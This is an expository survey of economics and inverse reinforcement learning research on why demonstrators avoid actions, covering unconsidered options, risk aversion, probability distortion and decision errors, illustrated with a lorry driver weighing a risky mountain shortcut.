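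Prices vary because the insurer calculates a base price for each customer, multiplies it by a fixed factor for each deductible, and adds a small fee. A customer with a higher base price pays more for the same extra cover, which moves all her cutoffs. By comparing customers with different base prices, the researchers can infer the distribution of risk aversion and how often each policy is in the choice set.

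In the basic version, base prices must be unrelated to risk aversion, and whether a customer considers a policy must depend on neither. Base prices must also vary enough to move at least one cutoff across the whole range of risk aversion. The independence assumptions are debatable, since an insurer sets the base price according to the customer's characteristics, and risk-averse people may consider different policies. The theory allows some forms of dependence between risk aversion and consideration. But with two policies and unrestricted dependence, the researcher must infer two unknowns from the one share observed at each price.

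The data cover 7,736 households that first bought car and home insurance from one American company between 2003 and 2007. Premiums varied widely. For collision cover with a 500-dollar deductible, they ranged from 53 dollars at the 1st percentile to 565 dollars at the 99th.

For collision cover, the estimates imply that every household considered the 1,000-dollar deductible and 92% considered the 500-dollar one. They considered the lower deductibles much less often, although the 250-dollar deductible would have been the most common choice if everyone had compared all five. The average coefficient of risk aversion was 0.0037 per dollar, which means paying 431 dollars to avoid a 10% chance of losing 1,000. When the researchers assumed that nearly everyone considered every policy, the average fell to 0.0025, which lowers that payment to 300 dollars. A learner that assumes people considered every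 policy will therefore underestimate how cautious they are, because some people buy risky policies without ever seeing the safer ones.

One pattern in the data is hard to explain unless some customers didn't consider every option. Lowering the deductible from 250 to 200 dollars cost as much as lowering it from 200 to 100, but bought only half as much extra cover. So anyone who finds the first reduction worthwhile should also take the second, however cautious they are. Yet 12.9% of households chose the 200-dollar deductible, about as many as chose the 100-dollar and 250-dollar ones combined. A standard model with softmax noise could not reproduce this, because it predicts fewer choices of an option that is never the best, but a model with missing options reproduced it closely. However, some of these customers may have seen all five prices and misjudged which was the best value, and the purchases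 alone cannot rule this out.

### When the main road gets worse

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl instead infer choice sets from how people respond when options get better or worse. A driver who compares both roads every day cares only about the difference in their travel times, so making the main road 10 minutes slower affects her choice as much as making the shortcut 10 minutes faster. The two changes have different effects on a driver who takes the main road out of habit and looks for alternatives only when that road gets bad enough.

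Suppose the shortcut is worth 5 minutes more than the main road, σ is 5 minutes, and the driver looks for alternatives on 20% of days. She then takes the shortcut on 15% of days. If the shortcut becomes 10 minutes faster, she takes it on 19% of days, because on most days she still doesn't think of it. If instead the main road becomes 10 minutes slower, and the delay makes her look for alternatives on 40% of days, she takes the shortcut on 38%. A driver who always compared the roads would go from 73% to 95% in both cases.

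In the simplest version of the method, a person either takes the default without thinking or compares everything. Let μ be the probability that she compares, p₀ the cost of the default, and p₁ the cost of the alternative. If s₀ and s₁ are their observed shares, then

change in ln μ per unit of p₀ = (1/s₁) × (change in s₁ per unit of p₀ − change in s₀ per unit of p₁).

The bracket is zero for someone who always compares. Adding up these changes over a range of default prices shows how μ varies. The level of μ comes from assuming that everyone starts comparing once the default becomes bad enough. In a second version, each product's probability of being in the choice set depends only on that product's characteristics.

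Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the second version with 149 students, who each made 50 choices from random selections of ten products at a campus bookshop. The researchers set the prices at random and made expensive products more likely to appear. A standard model that assumed all ten were always available estimated the effect of price at −0.05, less than a third of the −0.17 it produced with data on what each student had seen. The frequent display of expensive products had made students look less sensitive to price than they were. The model also rated rarely displayed products as unattractive, much as a reward learner would rate a road that few drivers know about. Two variants of the new method, which used only the choices and prices, produced estimates of −0.16 and −0.20. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had generated the selections with the same kind of rule that the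 method assumes.

They then combined the two versions to study prescription drug insurance for 79,286 older Americans, nearly 94% of whom kept their plan from the year before. If everyone had compared all the plans, so few switches would imply that switching felt as bad as losing $1,224. Once the model allowed for inattention, the estimate fell to $287, and only about 15% of people considered leaving their plan in a given year. People's apparent attitude to risk also reversed, from liking variable costs to disliking them.

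The clue can detect inattention but not an ordinary ban, because it works only if the choice set changes with the price or quality of an option. If 70% of drivers are barred from the pass however slow the main road is, the other 30% respond equally to a faster shortcut and a slower main road. The difference between the two responses is zero, just as it would be if everyone had the option, whereas the levelling-off test would still show a plateau. The exception is a ban that the authorities lift whenever the main road is badly congested. A slower main road then adds the shortcut to everyone's choice set, and the learner could mistake the changing rule for changing attention.

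### Bounds when little is assumed

Both methods give precise answers because they restrict how choice sets arise. Without such restrictions, as Molinari explains in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), different combinations of preferences and choice sets can fit the same choices equally well, so the researcher can report only a range.

Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues show how to calculate this range when the only restriction on choice sets is a minimum size. People may leave out any options for any reason, including reasons connected with their preferences. If there are five options and everyone considers at least three, each person must choose one of her three favourites, because at most two can be missing. A candidate distribution of preferences is acceptable if, for every group of options, the share of people who chose from the group is no larger than the share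 who would have at least one of its options in their top three.

They applied this to 111,890 households that bought collision cover from the same insurer between 1998 and 2007. The average coefficient of risk aversion was between 0.00105 and 0.00347. A person with the lower coefficient would pay about $162 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000, and a person with the higher one would pay about $407. If we also assume that the size of a household's choice set is unrelated to its risk aversion, more than three in four households must have had choice sets that lacked at least one option.

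The estimate in the same study depends on which of the stronger assumptions is used. The average coefficient was about 0.0017 when the researchers assumed that every choice set of a given size was equally likely, and about 0.0026 when they gave each deductible its own probability of being considered. Both estimates are precise and lie inside the wide range, so the data alone give no reason to prefer either.

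For the lorry driver, even assuming a minimum number of options can assume too much. If there are two roads and we assume she considers at least one, we can't infer anything about her preferences from her choice. If we assume she considers at least two, we rule out a ban from the start. The method is more useful if we add a coast road, because she can then consider at least two of the three roads without the shortcut ever being one of them. But if she takes the main road, we can infer only that it isn't her least favourite.

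With two roads, the researcher can instead assume a limit on how often a driver has only one option. Suppose no driver has only one option on more than 60% of trips, and the depot's drivers use the main road on 90% of trips. Then at least 75% of them must prefer it, because the remaining 25% would use it on at most 60% of their trips, and 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. However, a driver under a permanent ban has only one option on every trip, so this assumption also rules out such a ban.

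### What a learner infers from the wrong choice set

Robot learning has the same problem whenever a designer has to guess what the demonstrator could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger pack will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

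"Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference" sorts mistakes about the demonstrator's options into five classes, based on how the assumed choice set relates to the real one and whether the person had access to the best option across both sets. The classes exclude cases in which the robot observes a choice it had assumed was impossible, because it would then detect the mistake.

The experiment compared the classes on four simulated 400-square grids. Travellers start in one corner and gain 2 points for reaching the opposite one, and lava and time also affect the score. A simulated person chose the best of the routes available to her, and the robot estimated the reward function twice, once using her real choice set and once using the wrong one. Regret is how much lower the robot's true score was when it used the wrong set.

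| Class | Best option available to the person? | Assumed set compared with the real one | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | smaller | 0.04 |
| A2 | yes | larger | −0.04 |
| A3 | yes | overlapping | −0.001 |
| B2 | no | larger | 0.228 |
| B3 | no | overlapping | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes did no damage, but worst-case regret was 24.7 in B3, compared with 1.6 in B2. The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed sets turns one class into the other and reverses the sign of the regret.

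B3 is so harmful because it is the only class in which the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's assumed set. In A3 she picks the best option there is. In B2 the robot's set contains everything in hers, including the worse alternatives she rejected. In B3 the robot's set includes better routes she never had and may lack the ones she rejected. In one example, the person chose the less bad of two poor routes. The alternatives in the robot's set were all shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that she wanted long journeys and lava.

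The same could happen to the lorry driver. She wants to get home quickly, but her only real options are the 100-minute main road and a 160-minute back road. The designer doesn't know about the back road and assumes she could also take the 80-minute shortcut or a 70-minute motorway, though both are closed to her. She always takes the slowest of the three roads the designer considers, so the learner infers that she likes long drives. Adding the back road nearly corrects this, because the four roads then average 102.5 minutes and her 100-minute trips suggest a faint preference for shorter drives.

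Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err on the side of assuming a large choice set, but another of their experiments shows that this can also go wrong. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people take a goal to mean the end of a task. The robot also considered a route that avoided all the lava but never reached the goal. Without that option, the person took a long route through some lava, and the robot treated her choice as evidence of what she liked. Regret was 0.666, even though the assumed set differed from the real one only by including one extra route.

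Freedman and colleagues caution that their grids are toy environments and that they mostly drew choice sets at random, which is unrealistic. The averages therefore give little idea of how often serious errors would occur in practice. But the explanation for the reversal doesn't depend on the grids, and it means that a wrong choice set can distort everything the learner infers about a person, including how much she values her time.

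### How far the methods carry over

The formula for a hidden choice set applies to demonstrations unchanged, because each step of a Markov decision process is a choice from a set. The estimators are harder to transfer, partly because they were designed for single purchases. In a sequence, overlooking a later option changes the value of earlier actions. A driver who doesn't know about a lay-by near the summit may avoid the turning at the bottom, even though she has noticed the turning and is allowed to take it. A learner that estimated a separate choice set for each junction would look for the missing option at the bottom instead of near the summit.

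A bigger obstacle is that demonstrations rarely contain variation like that in the insurer's premiums, which differed more than tenfold between households and which customers could not set. The shortcut saves the same 20 minutes every day, and its toll is the same for everyone. Traffic varies, but a jam may both make the shortcut more valuable and lead drivers to look for another road. That suits the method of Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, provided the shortcut's own travel time also varies, but it violates the basic assumption of Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle that choice sets do not depend on price. A collector could create suitable variation by assigning drivers random bonuses, or by placing objects at random distances from a robot arm.

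Recording the same people in several tasks could also help. In *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, Barseghyan and Molinari (2023) study households that choose collision cover and other car cover together. They allow some households to weigh probabilities differently from others, and let the options in one kind of cover affect which ones people consider in the other. They separate choice sets from preferences by using differences between the two kinds of cover instead of independent price changes for each deductible. This might suit a depot whose drivers serve several routes, but it requires each driver's attitude to risk to be the same on every route, and it still needs prices that vary between people.

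None of this helps if nobody ever takes the action. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's formula divides by the alternative's share of choices, which is zero if nobody chose it. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle also modeled the joint choice of three deductibles, one for each kind of insurance, and 43 of the 120 possible combinations had no buyers. Their procedure gives all 43 a consideration probability of zero, "regardless of why they were not chosen". This is harmless when the aim is to estimate risk aversion from the other combinations. But if a learner has to infer why nobody uses the mountain road, the procedure simply assumes that nobody considered it.

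Even a reliable estimate of φ does not show why an option was missing from the demonstrator's choices. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle calculate that missing options cost the average household 50 dollars, and they note that this figure is the same whether an agent steered the customer or she had no time to compare. Barseghyan and Molinari add tight budgets and an overwhelming number of choices as possible causes. An economist can measure the loss without knowing the cause, but the cause matters for a driverless lorry, which should use a road that drivers merely overlooked and avoid one that is closed to it.

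Recording what demonstrators see could supply some of the missing information. Economists have used surveys and eye tracking for this, and a haulier could save the routes that a navigation app shows each driver. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl cite the economist Xavier Gabaix's warning that such records are only correlated with attention, since a person can look at an option without considering it. But if the app shows the shortcut every morning and the driver has tapped on it to check the travel time, she has noticed the road and must have some other reason for avoiding it.

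## Avoidance from risk aversion

A driver who has noticed the mountain shortcut and is free to use it may still stay on the main road because the shortcut is a gamble. It saves her 20 minutes on 98% of trips and loses her 480 on the other 2%, when she gets stuck. To compare a gamble with a safe option, economists use its certainty equivalent, the sure gain or loss that the person would find exactly as good. If u(x) is the driver's utility from gaining x minutes, the certainty equivalent CE solves

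u(CE) = 0.98 × u(20) + 0.02 × u(−480).

She is averse to this risk if CE is lower than the average gain of 10 minutes. For the cautious driver (k = 0.005), CE is −20 minutes, so she would give up as much as 30 minutes on average to avoid the gamble. Economists call this amount the risk premium.

### Other reasons for disliking a gamble

Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues explain in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* that, in standard theory, people's attitudes to risk can differ either because their utility functions curve differently or because they hold different beliefs about the odds. The cautious driver's utility function is curved, so each extra minute of delay hurts her more than the one before. Economists have since added other explanations, and a learner that sees only choices can mistake any of them for curvature.

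One is loss aversion, in which a loss relative to a reference point counts for more than a gain of the same size. Suppose the driver's reference point is her usual arrival time, and a minute lost counts λ times as much as a minute gained. The shortcut is then worth 0.98 × 20 − λ × 0.02 × 480, which is negative when λ is above about 2. In a later version by Kőszegi and Rabin, the reference point is what she expects to happen, so getting stuck hurts more because she might not have got stuck. A chance p of getting stuck then counts as p + Λp(1 − p), where Λ measures her loss aversion. If Λ is about 3.1, a 2% chance counts as 8%, and the shortcut is worth 20 − 0.08 × 500 = −20.

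A driver may also give small probabilities too much weight. She knows the chance is 2% but treats it as 8% when she decides, so the shortcut is again worth −20. A pessimistic driver actually believes the chance is 8%, and the calculation is the same.

These four drivers value the shortcut equally on an ordinary day but respond differently to changes. The table shows the shortcut's value to each driver, in minutes. The values for overweighting are based on the assumption that a 5% chance counts as 11%, a figure economists estimated from insurance choices.

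| Reason for disliking the gamble | Ordinary day | Delay when stuck halved | Driver learns that the chance is 2% | Chance rises to 5%, and she knows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved utility | −20 | +10 | −20 | −69 |
| Loss aversion (Kőszegi and Rabin) | −20 | 0 | −20 | −78 |
| Overweighting | −20 | 0 | −20 | −35 |
| Pessimistic belief | −20 | 0 | +10 | −5 |

Halving the delay distinguishes curved utility from the other three reasons for avoidance, and raising the chance of a breakdown distinguishes loss aversion from overweighting. Only the pessimist changes her mind after seeing the breakdown statistics.

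### Price lists

The most direct way to measure risk aversion is to offer people gambles. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave participants a list of paired lotteries, one safer and one riskier. The riskier lottery becomes more attractive further down the list, and the later a person switches to the riskier lottery, the more risk-averse she is.

A haulier could make a similar list with delays measured in minutes. On each row, the driver chooses between a 2% chance of a 500-minute delay and a sure delay that rises from 10 minutes on the first row to 50 on the last. A driver who cares only about the average delay takes the gamble as soon as the sure delay exceeds 10 minutes. The cautious driver still accepts a sure delay of 40 minutes but gambles at 50, so her certainty equivalent is a delay of between 40 and 50 minutes.

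The haulier can't tell from a list like this why she is cautious, because the drivers who overweight the risk or are pessimistic about it also switch at about 40 minutes. A driver who gives extra weight to losses relative to her usual arrival time switches at 10, just as she would if she went by averages, because every option on the list is a loss to her and λ cancels out. The haulier would conclude that she doesn't mind risk, although she refuses the shortcut.

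According to a follow-up by Holt and Laury with the same title, participants were risk-averse even when less than five dollars was at stake. They became much more risk-averse when real payments were greatly increased, but increasing hypothetical payments had no significant effect. This matters for demonstrations in a simulator, where a crash has no real consequences. A person who takes a risk there may refuse it on a real road, and raising the simulated damage may not make her more careful.

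Measured risk aversion also depends on which rows the list includes. *Measuring risk aversion with lists* (Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre) found that removing some rows from a Holt–Laury list systematically lowered it. A designer who uses k from one list to interpret a driving log will carry over this bias.

### What insurance deductibles reveal

Insurance customers gamble with their own money, and an insurer's records contain the prices of the options they turned down. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, used the choices of 4,170 households, each of which picked a deductible for collision cover, for other damage to the car, and for the home. They predicted each household's chance of making a claim from more than a million annual records for each type of policy. They then estimated two things at once: the curvature of the utility function, r, and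 the probability Ω(μ) that a household acts on when its true chance of a claim is μ. A policy with premium p and deductible d has the utility

U = −[p + Ω(μ)d] − (r/2)[(1 − Ω(μ))p² + Ω(μ)(p + d)²].

The first bracket is the average cost at the distorted probability. The second squares the losses, which gives large losses disproportionate weight.

A single choice between two deductibles cannot separate r from Ω. Suppose a household with a 5% chance of a claim pays $200 for a policy with a $1,000 deductible, and would pay up to $50 more to lower the deductible to $500. The household may have no curvature in its utility and treat the chance as 10%, since 10% of $500 is $50, or it may use the correct 5% and have an r of 0.00222. The two explanations imply different payments for lowering the deductible again, from $500 to $250. The household that distorts the probability would pay up to another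 $25, half as much for half the reduction. The one with curved utility would pay only $18.61, because it has already insured the part of the loss it most wanted to avoid. A third deductible can therefore separate the two explanations, provided that prices vary for reasons unrelated to households' attitudes to risk.

When the researchers assumed that households used the true probabilities, they estimated r at 0.0129. When they allowed for distorted probabilities, the estimate fell to 0.00064, about a twentieth of that. Households treated a 2% chance as about 8%, a 5% chance as 11% and a 10% chance as 16%. For a household with a 2% chance of a claim, lowering the deductible from $1,000 to $500 saves $10 on average. The household would pay $14 for the lower deductible with the estimated curvature alone, $42 with the distortion alone, and $57 with both.

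Loss aversion alone does not explain these figures. The original version cannot explain risk aversion in insurance choices, because every outcome is a loss. In the Kőszegi–Rabin version, the distortion grows too quickly as the probability rises. A Λ large enough to raise a 2% chance to 8% would raise a 10% chance to about 38%, far above the estimated 16%.

The estimate of curvature is less robust than the estimate of distortion. When Barseghyan and colleagues let households differ in ways the data did not record, the average r more than doubled. When they halved σ, the assumed noise in households' choices, r fell almost to zero. The estimated distortion stayed large in both cases. Estimates of caution from demonstrations may be similarly sensitive to the assumed noise, since σ is rarely known there. The model also assumes that each household compared every deductible on offer, which the work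 on unnoticed options calls into question.

The study cannot show whether households knew the odds and gave them too much weight or had the odds wrong. The researchers point out that the difference doesn't matter for predicting simple choices like these, but does matter for deciding whether to inform people about their risks. A learner needs the distinction to tell whether the avoidance reflects an attitude it may need to respect or a false belief it should correct.

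### Tastes and beliefs

*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) uses the ultimatum game to show how choices depend on both what people want and what they expect. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters had taken as evidence that people value fairness.

Manski considers six types of proposer. Each either wants as much money as possible or cares equally about both players' payoffs, and each holds one of three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six types offer half, including a selfish proposer who believes that the chance of acceptance rises from zero for an offer of nothing to certainty at an even split. An even split maximizes that proposer's expected payoff.

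Manski finds it implausible that people know the true odds, as economists usually assume. People trying to learn the odds face the same problems economists do, including small samples and missing information. A wrong assumption about people's beliefs can reverse a conclusion about their tastes. In Manski's model of schooling, some young people ignore their own ability when they estimate how much education will raise their earnings. A researcher who assumes they take ability into account may conclude that they don't care about earnings at all.

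His remedy is to ask people for their probabilities, which the insurance study lacked. Suppose the haulier asks the driver how many times in 100 crossings she would expect to get stuck. If she says eight, her belief is enough to explain why she avoids the shortcut, and the learner need not assume curvature. If she says two, pessimism is an unlikely explanation, and her choice must reflect curvature, overweighting, loss aversion, or a reason unrelated to risk.

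Answers to such questions are imperfect evidence, because a person may not have a precise probability in mind. Manski suggests letting people give a range instead. If a driver answers "between one and ten", her log is compatible with anything from a strong dislike of risk to none. He also observes that predicting behaviour in new conditions may require knowing how people would form their expectations there, which a single survey does not show.

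Another approach infers beliefs from a richer set of choices. *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* (Starc, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) shows that suitable variation in insurance plans can separate risk preferences from risk types. The method doesn't require claims records or assume that people know the true odds, so it could suit a task where nobody knows how often an action fails. But the collector would have to offer demonstrators the equivalent of a range of insurance plans, such as different guarantees of how soon a recovery truck will arrive.

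### Separating risk from hassle

Someone who picks a safe option because it is convenient can look risk-averse. Handel and Kolstad (2013), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, studied this problem at an American firm with more than 50,000 employees. The firm offered two health plans that covered the same doctors and treatments. One was expensive but paid most medical bills, and the other was cheaper but had a high deductible. Many employees chose the expensive plan even though they could expect to save a lot with the cheaper one at little additional risk.

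Shortly after employees chose their plans, the researchers surveyed a random sample of 4,500 of them. They asked what the employees knew about each plan, what medical costs they expected, and how much time and trouble they thought each plan would involve. They then linked each person's answers to their plan choices and medical claims.

About 20% of respondents wrongly believed that the expensive plan gave access to more doctors and treatments, and another 30% weren't sure. Those with the false belief gave up an average of $2,267 more by choosing the expensive plan than correctly informed people did. The median employee also gave up $119 to avoid each extra hour of hassle they expected from the cheaper plan.

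Handel and Kolstad express their estimates of risk aversion as the loss that would make a person indifferent between taking and refusing a bet with equal chances of winning $1,000 and losing that amount. A smaller loss means greater risk aversion. The last column converts each loss into the coefficient k of exponential utility.

| What the model includes | Loss at which the average employee is indifferent | Implied k, per dollar |
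|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion and health risk only | $367 | 0.0016 |
| Also inertia | $812 | 0.00023 |
| Also information and hassle | $913 | 0.0001 |

A risk-neutral person would accept the bet up to a loss of $1,000, so the full model leaves little risk aversion. Most of the change comes from accounting for inertia, the tendency to stay in the same plan, which Handel and Kolstad estimated by comparing new employees with existing ones. Adding the survey answers accounts for the smaller move from $812 to $913, but still cuts the implied k by more than half. They also report in the version published in 2015 that their measures of information and hassle meaningfully affect the estimates of risk preferences.

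The difference matters if the firm withdraws the expensive plan. The average loss from the added risk would be $511 per person in the simplest model, $148 in the model that adds inertia, and $62 in the full model. The missing information would stop mattering once everyone was in the cheaper plan, because a mistaken belief that it covered fewer doctors would not change its coverage. Time and hassle might remain a real burden. A haulier deciding whether to send every lorry over the pass would likewise have to separate the drivers' reasons for avoiding it.

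This is the closest precedent for using demonstration data to tell whether people avoid an action because it is risky or because it is a hassle. Expected hassle works as an excluded variable because it changes how burdensome a plan is but, by assumption, not a person's attitude to risk. A haulier could ask drivers how long they expect the toll paperwork to take and whether they believe the recovery service covers the pass. If drivers who expect more paperwork avoid the road more often when the risk is the same, part of their avoidance is due to the hassle.

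The weakness is that people may adjust their answers to justify a choice they have already made, or know more about a plan because they have used it. Handel and Kolstad ran several checks for both problems. A collector can reduce the first problem by asking before the driver chooses. The size and even the direction of the effect will differ elsewhere. In this firm the safe plan seemed easier to use, so ignoring hassle exaggerated risk aversion. If the main road required the paperwork instead, ignoring that paperwork would make drivers look less risk-averse than they are.

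### Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that demonstrators maximize expected reward, so the methods have to explain caution as part of the reward. If a driver avoided a mountain road out of caution, these methods would infer a penalty for the road itself, and the penalty would remain after the risk was gone. Risk-sensitive methods estimate the demonstrator's attitude to risk separately from the reward.

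*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), by Singh, Majumdar, Pavone and colleagues, estimates a cost function and a coherent risk measure from people's decisions. A person with such a measure acts as if she considered a set of possible probabilities and planned for the worst one. If the driver's set of chances of getting stuck runs from 1% to 8%, she counts the risk as 0.08 × 500 = 40 minutes. If the set contains only the true 2%, she decides by the average outcome, and if it extends to 100%, she plans as if she will certainly get stuck.

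In driving tests, the method reproduced styles from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral and described participants' behaviour more accurately than a model based on averages, especially when a collision was possible. But a coherent risk measure always changes in proportion to the loss, so it predicts that the driver with curved utility values the shortcut at 0 when the delay halves, whereas the true value is +10. The learner could not discover this error from a log with only one level of risk.

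Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose which risks the expert faces. Their algorithm varies the probabilities of disturbances so that each decision is likely to reveal a part of the expert's set that earlier decisions had not revealed. In their experiments, the estimates converged faster and varied less. Someone collecting data from the driver could do the same by concentrating on days when the chance of getting stuck is near the level at which she seems to change her mind.

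*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Ratliff and Mazumdar, uses value functions like those in behavioural economics and adjusts their parameters until the model reproduces the observed behaviour. The tests used artificial agents in a grid world and in a ride-sharing problem whose parameters came from real data. They show that the method can recover an agent's attitude to risk when the agent follows the assumed kind of model, but a real demonstrator may not follow it.

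Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, go furthest in working out what such data can reveal. In their model, a person picks the policy π with the highest value of

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)],

where the r's are the rewards over H steps and U is her utility from their total. They assume that the learner knows the rewards and has to find only U. Estimating both at once requires fewer assumptions, but they describe it as the most challenging version of the problem and leave it open.

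Lazzati and Metelli prove that the utility function U has no effect on behaviour when the outcome of every action is certain, because any increasing function ranks guaranteed total rewards in the same order. Demonstrations on a road where nothing can go wrong therefore contain no information about caution, however many there are. A single environment with random outcomes is not enough either, because many utility functions can fit the same behaviour there and yet imply different choices once the odds or the rewards change. They also show that U becomes unique if the learner sees everything the person would be willing to do in every possible environment. Nobody could collect that much data, but each additional environment can rule out more candidates.

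Lazzati and Metelli's model also lets people's caution depend on their earlier gains. Someone who has already earned 1,000 euros may gamble on winning 150 more, while someone who has earned nothing takes a sure 50. Exponential utility can't represent this, because it makes people equally cautious whatever they have already gained. When Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a small five-step problem, ten gave answers that depended on their earlier gains. The questions were hypothetical and the sample was tiny and unusual, but the answers suggest that a learner should record whether the driver is ahead of or behind schedule when she reaches the turning.

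*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) addressed demonstrators who often choose wrongly. The learner starts with a list of candidate risk measures and updates their probabilities after each choice by a simulated agent. Even when the agent picked its preferred option only 60% of the time, the learner could tentatively identify its attitude to risk after about 100 rounds. If the true measure was missing from the list, the learner settled on a similar one. In one such case, the probability it assigned to the substitute approached 100%, so a high probability does not show that the list contains the true measure.

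### Recording the same action at different risks

Demonstrations can support these methods only if the same action appears at several known levels of risk. Suppose the cautious driver has a colleague who judges routes by their average time but dislikes the toll as much as losing 30 minutes. On an ordinary day, the shortcut is worth −20 to both of them, and a 25-minute bonus would persuade both to take it. On a dry summer day with no chance of getting stuck, it is worth +20 to the cautious driver and −10 to her colleague. Varying the risk therefore distinguishes caution from dislike of the toll, which the bonus does not do.

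To find the reason for the caution, the collector also has to vary the length of the delay independently of its probability, as the deductibles did with the size of a loss. DellaVigna (2018), in *Structural Behavioral Economics*, points out that experimenters can add conditions just to make a model easier to estimate, while researchers using existing records can't. A haulier could guarantee recovery within four hours at some depots but not others, and post a notice at every depot giving the day's chance of getting stuck. Without the posted figure, drivers might respond to imagined risks or ignore real ones they hadn't heard about.

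Collecting such data means asking people to consider actions that may harm them. Ratliff and Mazumdar warn that demonstrators who face very high risks may drop out. Those who stay are likely to be the boldest, so the learner will underestimate how cautious drivers are in general. A simulator removes the danger, but also the real stakes that made Holt and Laury's participants more careful.

The inference also depends on whose loss is measured. The 500 minutes may be the haulier's loss when a lorry gets stuck, while the driver fears for her job. If getting stuck is as bad for her as losing 2,000 minutes, a 2% chance of it is an expected loss of 40 minutes, and she avoids the shortcut without being risk-averse. A learner that used the haulier's 500 would infer a k of about 0.005 and might make a driverless lorry equally risk-averse. The opposite error is just as easy to make. An operator who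 steers a robot arm from another room risks the owner's equipment rather than his own hands, so he may demonstrate movements that nobody standing next to the robot would attempt.

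## Avoidance from misjudgement

A lorry driver can know every fact about the mountain shortcut and still misjudge its value. Suppose a notice at the depot tells her that the road saves 20 minutes but carries a 2% chance of losing 500. The average loss from that risk is 10 minutes, which leaves a net saving of 10. If she doesn't do the calculation and the risk feels as bad as losing 40 minutes, she values the shortcut at −20 and stays on the main road, just like the cautious driver. Only showing both drivers the calculation reveals the difference. The driver who misjudged the road should change her mind, whereas the cautious one can agree with the arithmetic and still refuse the shortcut.

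*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) calls a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information and aims as the person, but could calculate perfectly, would choose differently. The paper avoids the word "mistake" because a rule of thumb may be sensible for someone who would otherwise have to spend effort on the decision. A driverless lorry can multiply with almost no effort, so there is no reason for it to copy even a sensible rule of thumb.

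People can misunderstand their options, or understand them and fail to pick the best one. Bernheim and colleagues add that people might have the wrong aims, but they doubt that any evidence could prove this. If a driver understands everything that could happen on each road and still thinks the shortcut isn't worth the risk, no further fact can show she is wrong.

### Random errors that look like caution

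Careless choices can make a person look cautious or bold, depending on how the experimenter lays out the options. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, using a large sample of Danish adults.

Participants worked through price lists like Holt and Laury's, with ten rows and a choice between a safer and a riskier lottery on each. Suppose a person would choose the safer lottery on n rows if she paid attention, but picks at random on a fraction e of the rows. On average, her number of safe choices is then

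n + e(5 − n).

In one list, someone who compares only average payoffs should choose the safer lottery on two rows. Errors raise her count to 2 + 3e, which makes her look risk-averse. In the other list, the riskier lottery has smaller top prizes and becomes attractive further down, so a mildly risk-averse person should choose the safer one on more than five rows. Errors lower her count, which makes her look less risk-averse than she is.

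Andersson and colleagues compared these counts with scores on a test of 20 pattern puzzles. People with higher scores made fewer safe choices on the list where errors look like caution (correlation −0.07) and more on the other list (+0.11). The signs were also opposite among 905 people who took both lists, and the same people can't be both more and less risk-averse than everyone else. When the researchers let the amount of random error vary with the scores, the apparent link between scores and risk aversion disappeared. They suspect the same problem affected an earlier study, which found more risk aversion among trainee truckers with lower scores.

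A learner can mistake misjudgement for avoidance if it assumes that all demonstrators are equally consistent. Suppose the shortcut is worth +10 minutes to two drivers, but σ is 5 minutes for one and 20 for the other. They take it on 88% and 62% of trips. A learner that uses a σ of 5 for both will value the shortcut at only +2.5 for the erratic driver, and may infer that something about the road bothers her. If the shortcut were worth −10 to both, the erratic driver would take it on 38% of trips and the consistent one on 12%, so the learner would underestimate how much the erratic driver minds it. To avoid these errors, a collector can record each person in situations where the action is worth taking and in others where it isn't, and estimate σ separately for each person.

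Random errors alone cannot explain why a driver never takes the shortcut, because they pull the share of trips on it towards one half. If misjudgement is the explanation, she must be making the same error every day.

### Pricing boxes with and without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, looked for consistent errors by taking the risk out of lotteries while leaving their description unchanged. He asked people to price sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. In the lottery version, a computer opened one box at random and paid out its contents. In the "mirror" version, the computer added up the contents of all 100 and divided by 100, so the set paid $22.50 for certain.

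Nobody's attitude to risk can justify pricing this mirror at anything other than 22.50. Any other price is a mistake that loses money.

Each participant priced lotteries and mirrors in 12 tasks. Ten involved a gain or a loss of $25 with a probability of 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90%. The other two combined a possible gain with a possible loss to measure loss aversion. Of the experiment's 673 participants, 184 took the main version.

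In the lotteries, people behaved as Oprea expected from earlier studies. They overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, and did the reverse for losses. They also gave losses more weight than equal gains. The same patterns appeared in the mirrors, where the misvaluation of small and large chances was 97% as strong and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in one version tended to show them strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed them in the lotteries but not in the mirrors.

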